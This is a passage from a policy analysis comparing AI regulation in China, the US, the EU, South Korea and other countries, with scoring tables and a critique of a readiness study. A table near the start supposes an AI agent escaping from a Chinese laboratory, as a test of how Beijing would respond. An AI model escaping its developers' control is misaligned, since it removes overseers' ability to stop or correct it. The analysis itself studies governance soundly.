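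The Shenzhen meeting also shows the connection between chips and the safety talks. It came days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI technology, and the economist Alicia García-Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral". But China kept its promise to cooperate on AI while threatening to retaliate over chips. If the safety talks were mainly leverage, this was an obvious moment to suspend them. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, had even recommended keeping chips out of the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's hard line on imports of Nvidia chips also makes it harder to argue that its safety diplomacy is mostly a way to get them.

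The explanations overlap, and different parts of the government may have different motives. A few future events would help to separate them.

| Event | If conviction dominates | If standing dominates | If leverage dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington eases its chip controls | China keeps working on safety | China keeps the talks visible | China loses interest |
| An agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory | Beijing warns other countries quickly, in private if necessary | Beijing hides it unless disclosure brings credit | Beijing asks for something in return |
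| WAICO decides how to spend its money | Testing and incident reporting get a real share | Nearly all of it goes to training and infrastructure | Members campaign against export controls |
| The CAC finishes the agent standard | It covers unreleased models and requires proof that people can stop them | It contains strong language and few tests | It has no bearing on the talks |

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes giving the State Council explicit legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system in extreme cases, under strict conditions that prevent abuse. Adopting this proposal would be the most demanding test of Chinese officials' conviction about catastrophic risk. It would earn China little praise from WAICO's members and wouldn't persuade Washington to supply chips, and it could deprive a Chinese company of its best model.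 Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers don't yet agree on the need for a general AI law, which would provide the basis for this authority.

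## Was the retreat worldwide or a local political cycle?

China's AI safety diplomacy benefits from the impression that the West has lost interest. How long that advantage lasts depends on why Western governments eased their rules. If a new American president was the main cause, another president could reverse the change. If every country was responding to the same pressure, the easing should last longer, and China would look more unusual for adding rules at the same time.

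In a worldwide trend, most countries would ease regulation at about the same time, whoever governed them. In a local political cycle, easing would follow changes of government, and later governments could undo it. The explanation could also be mixed, with governments everywhere feeling similar pressure to compete in AI but domestic politics determining how far each gave way. This explanation is the hardest to disprove because every country has some competition and some politics. It is useful only if countries under the same pressure acted differently for identifiable domestic reasons.

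*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that governments worldwide have put development at the centre of AI policy since 2025 and given less emphasis to security. Its evidence includes American deregulation, the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, and investment plans in India and Brazil. It also says that the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026 shifted their focus from safety to innovation and investment. Most of this evidence concerns priorities and spending. Brazil's plan to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI, for example, removes no safety duty, so it doesn't count as a retreat under the definition used here.

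### South Korea's binding law and suspended fines

South Korea is the best test outside China and the West because it passed a binding law, changed government and then had to decide how strictly to apply the law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol. The liberal Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

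The Act has three main sets of duties. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are using AI and label content that people could mistake for real. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as energy, health and lending, need a user protection plan, human oversight and records of their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of "high-performance" AI must manage risks throughout the system's life. The threshold for "high-performance" AI is 10^26 operations, as in California's law.

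The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports the government's claim that no other country had put safety duties for frontier AI into law. That is doubtful, because the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025. The Korean duties also applied to nobody at first. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026), the science ministry said that no AI system at home or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI. Yet outside estimates already put some of xAI's models above the computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The ministry probably excluded them because it also considers a system's technical level and other conditions.

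The high-impact category was almost as empty. The ministry applies it only to systems that work without human intervention, which excludes software that recommends job applicants to a human recruiter. By September 2026, companies had asked the ministry only about ten times whether their systems were high-impact, according to OhmyNews.

Penalties are light too. A company that ignores a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300), a small fraction of California's maximum. The ministry has also suspended fines and investigations for at least a year, though the US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

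South Korea therefore resembles the EU. It passed its first binding AI law, then weakened it before companies had to comply. Weakening the law was a retreat, but from a much higher level of regulation than the country had in January 2024.

The timing partly fits a local cycle. Lee's government drafted the soft enforcement rules, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that they followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". But in April 2025, before Lee took office, Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker from his party, had already proposed postponing the regulatory duties for three years. The new government was also less lenient than some companies wanted. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves.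 In April 2026 Choi Min-hee, also from Lee's party and chair of the responsible parliamentary committee, rejected renewed calls to suspend them, according to ZDNet Korea. She wanted to see the law operate for a year first.

Members of both main parties proposed tightening the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. A conservative proposed letting the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. A member of the ruling party wanted companies to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance. Other bills would ease the law, for example by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling duty.

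In November the presidential AI strategy committee chose a middle course. It decided that ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee allowed for fast legislation if AI misuse endangers people's lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate. It also set up a task force on superintelligence, which is to propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

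### Japan, Vietnam, Canada, India and Brazil

A simple worldwide trend or a simple local cycle should also explain what other countries did.

| Country | Main events | Does it bind developers? | Did a change of government come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act passed December 2024, in force January 2026; fines suspended | Yes, but lightly | Yes, though pressure to postpone began earlier |
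| Japan | AI promotion law passed May 2025, fully in force that September | It asks companies to cooperate and sets no penalties | New prime ministers, same leading party |
| Vietnam | AI law passed December 2025, in force March 2026 | Yes, with extra time for existing systems | No |
| Canada | Bill of June 2022 lapsed on 6 January 2025 | It never became law | No |
| India | Permission rule dropped March 2024; guidelines issued November 2025; labelling rules from February 2026 | The guidelines don't; the labelling rules do | No |
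| Brazil | Senate passed a bill in December 2024; not known to have become law | No | No |

Vietnam is the clearest exception to a worldwide easing. It passed a law with duties for high-risk AI less than a month after the European Commission proposed delaying similar duties in the EU. Vietnam also wants foreign investment and a domestic AI industry, so competitive pressure doesn't always lead governments to deregulate.

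Japan came closer to the pattern that Yao describes. Early in 2024, lawmakers in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The law that passed a year later promotes AI research and use, and leaves most safety expectations to voluntary guidelines. Japan gave up a stricter plan, much as Britain did, but it did not remove any existing duties.

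Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems. It lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all pending bills. That was two weeks before Trump took office, so his revocation of Biden's order can't have caused the lapse. The lapse was more accidental than deliberate, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, who belonged to the same party, chose not to revive the bill. Carney's AI minister said he wanted to put less weight on regulation.

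India eased even earlier. In March 2024 its IT ministry told companies to get government permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks. Narendra Modi was prime minister throughout, and the American election was still eight months away.

Shortly before passing Brazil's AI bill, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from its list of high-risk systems. Like the 2023 changes to China's draft rules, this softened a proposal without weakening any existing duty.

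### Scores for January 2024 and late 2026

Many governments abandoned or diluted plans, but that doesn't mean they regulate AI less than before. The four criteria used throughout can be scored from 0 to 2 for each country:

- **Coverage:** 1 for particular services or companies, 2 for AI across most of the economy.
- **Legal force:** 1 for binding duties that apply only in part of the country or only require disclosure, 2 for wider national duties.
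- **Frontier reach:** 1 for general guidance or a research institute, 2 for duties or tests designed around frontier risks.
- **Enforcement:** 1 if a regulator can punish companies, 2 if it has publicly done so.

Voluntary measures count towards coverage and reach, so G7 members score points in January 2024 for the group's voluntary code for advanced AI. Bills, drafts and narrow rules on matters such as election deepfakes are not counted. Each cell gives the four scores in the order above, then the total out of 8.

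| Jurisdiction | January 2024 | Late 2026 | Binding frontier duty, January 2024 | Binding frontier duty, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1+2+0+1 = 4 | 2+2+1+2 = 7 | No | No |
| US, federal measures only | 1+1+2+1 = 5 | 1+0+2+0 = 3 | Yes, reporting | No |
| US, including states | 1+1+2+1 = 5 | 1+1+2+1 = 5 | Yes, reporting | Yes, in California |
| UK | 1+0+2+0 = 3 | 1+0+2+0 = 3 | No | No |
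| EU | 1+0+1+0 = 2 | 2+2+2+1 = 7 | No | Yes |
| South Korea | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | 1+2+1+0 = 4 | No | On paper |
| Japan | 1+0+1+0 = 2 | 1+0+1+0 = 2 | No | No |
| Vietnam | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | 2+2+0+1 = 5 | No | No |
| Canada | 1+0+1+0 = 2 | 1+0+1+0 = 2 | No | No |
| India | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | 1+1+1+1 = 4 | No | No |
| Brazil | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | 0+0+0+0 = 0 | No | No |

These scores are rough judgements, and another assessor could reasonably change several of them by a point. The direction of change is more reliable. China, the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and India all score higher than in January 2024. Only the US federal government scores lower, and state laws offset that drop. This is strong evidence against a worldwide fall in AI regulation.

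The totals also don't show the EU's retreat. The AI Act wasn't in force in January 2024, so the EU's score rises even though the Digital Omnibus delayed part of the law. A comparison with what the EU had planned for late 2026 would show a loss. South Korea's score has the same problem. Both governments have more AI law than before, but it is weaker than they promised.

Counting only binding frontier duties erases China's gain, because neither its registration test nor its labels cover dangerous capabilities. In January 2024, the United States had the only such duty, the reporting requirement in Biden's order. By late 2026, the EU and California had stronger ones, and South Korea had one that might eventually apply to a model. By this measure, parts of the West moved ahead of China during the supposed retreat.

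Vietnam's total shows why the narrower count is needed. Vietnam scores two points more than Britain, although Britain's institute has far more experience testing models for dangerous capabilities.

### The World Internet Conference's readiness study

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 study compares 24 countries, including all six in the first table above, as well as China, the United States and Britain. The comparison is based on 130 yes-or-no questions about laws, institutions and official actions, grouped into 22 indicators across six dimensions. It uses public information up to 31 August 2026.

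Each country receives a tier for each indicator, from S (the highest) down to D, based on fixed conditions. For incident reporting, for example, tier A requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of authorities handling an actual AI incident since 2024. The study describes tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A | Weakest indicator, and countries in tier S or A |
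|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Government resources and implementation: 7 |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | System registration, auditing and anomaly detection: 6 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: 7 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Deployment controls: 5 |
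| Accountability, including agents and open models | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models: 5 |

The pattern is plausible because governments find it easier to appoint a committee or adopt a standard than to hire people who can test a model. High-income countries did much better overall than upper-middle-income countries and the three poorest countries in the sample, and those two groups were at similar levels.

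The study can't show whether governance was advancing or retreating, because it is a first edition with no earlier scores to compare. It counts rules in force but wouldn't show that one of them started sixteen months late. It also doesn't give countries total scores, so it can't confirm the ranking above.

Some of its conditions are easy to meet. On laws and policies, it counts a bill before the legislature as dedicated legislation, as well as a law that promotes AI without imposing duties. A country with either of these and one official investigation of an AI product would reach tier A.

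The study's Chinese leadership is a reason for more caution. Zeng Yi's co-lead works at Cambridge, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. Contributors included CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, so some participants belong to the system the study assesses. The choice of indicators may matter more than any deliberate bias. A country can reach tier A on deployment controls if it requires filings for high-risk or frontier systems, has the power to suspend them and has used that power. The CAC could plausibly meet all three conditions by taking down an unregistered chatbot, without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

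Other indicators cover areas where Britain is strong, such as published red-team results. The study also identifies weaknesses that China shares, especially in incident reporting. It includes the conditions for every tier, so outsiders could repeat the assessment and challenge the results.

### What caused the easing

The American election explains the largest single retreat. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. A local political cycle explains the later partial return to testing less well, because the same president ordered it before the midterm elections.

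Europe had no change of government like America's before the delay. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission before and after the 2024 elections, although the new Parliament was further to the right. The debate about Europe's economic weakness was a stronger influence. In September 2024 the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report for the Commission arguing that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were also running late, so without a delay companies would have had to comply with the law before they had the standards meant to help them do so.

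The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, so R1 can't explain the revocation or the end of Canada's bill two weeks earlier. It probably made later arguments for easing AI rules more persuasive by suggesting that Western companies had a smaller lead than they thought. Korean start-ups used a similar argument. In January 2026, Lee Ho-young, who runs the start-up Toonsquare, warned that inflexible rules could set Korean companies back while Chinese and Indian rivals caught up, according to ZDNet Korea.

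DeepSeek's success also weakens that argument, because the company developed under binding AI rules. Mint cites a Stanford count of 35 notable Chinese models in 2025, compared with 59 American ones. Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar, concludes that well-designed regulation leaves companies free to compete: "Just look at China." But China's rules mainly control content and public services, so its experience offers little evidence of how much a strict test for biological or cyber risks would burden a developer.

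Companies lobbied in nearly every case, from Indian start-ups to the Korean companies that asked for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Because companies nearly always want lighter rules, lobbying explains the direction of the pressure better than its timing. Lobbying also doesn't always succeed. The US Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws that American technology companies had supported.

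The incidents of 2026 pushed against the retreat. After Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, Washington adopted voluntary testing and an accord with companies. In South Korea, lawmakers proposed state control of high-risk models on 3 August, saying that powerful AI had made new threats to national security real. The agent bill dates from 25 June, before the break-in, so worry about agents was already growing. The EU could use powers it had scheduled years earlier. Governments responded differently to the same incidents largely because they already had different institutions and laws.

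Competition for investment and domestic politics together best explain these cases. Competition affected nearly all of them, and governments of both the left and the right gave way to it, but it didn't stop Vietnam from passing a law. Domestic politics explains why the United States removed a reporting duty outright, the EU postponed duties, and South Korea kept its law but suspended the fines. It also makes the American retreat easier to reverse than the European one. A new president could restore the reporting duty by executive order if the legal authority survives, while the EU would need to amend its law again to bring its deadlines forward.

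### Does China have its own cycle?

According to a related theory, Chinese AI policy also goes through cycles, even though Xi has been in power throughout. On this view, Beijing tightens AI rules when it feels technologically and economically strong, and relaxes them when it fears falling behind.

At first glance, China's regulation seems to follow a local political cycle. Between 2020 and 2022, regulators cracked down on large internet platforms and wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. American chip controls and ChatGPT then shocked China in late 2022, while its economy was struggling. The CAC softened its generative-AI rules in July 2023. After DeepSeek restored confidence in early 2025, the government made labels compulsory, regulated companion chatbots and proposed export controls on large models.

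The dates don't fit a local political cycle neatly. The 2023 rules were softer than their draft but still imposed new binding duties. TC260 wrote its detailed registration test in February 2024, during the supposedly relaxed period. The CAC published its draft labelling rules in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so R1's success can't have started the tightening.

China has also been less strict since 2025 than the theory suggests. Beijing weakened its promise of an AI law, and its policy on AI agents carries no penalties. AI Plus raises its adoption target to over 90% by 2030, according to Mint. Officials are regulating products more closely while pushing companies to deploy them faster.

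China kept adding rules in every phase. Regulators' demands on industry rose and fell, and even that pattern varied by product. Two turns in six years are too few to establish a regular cycle, especially when the starting dates can be chosen to fit. A better test would come if Chinese developers fell well behind again or the economy weakened sharply. If the cycle theory is right, the CAC would then soften its drafts and approve services more easily.

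If the theory is even partly right, the contrast between China and the United States depends heavily on the starting date. China softened its draft rules in July 2023, and Biden imposed reporting duties on frontier developers that October. A comparison written at the end of that year would have shown the United States tightening its rules while China eased its own.
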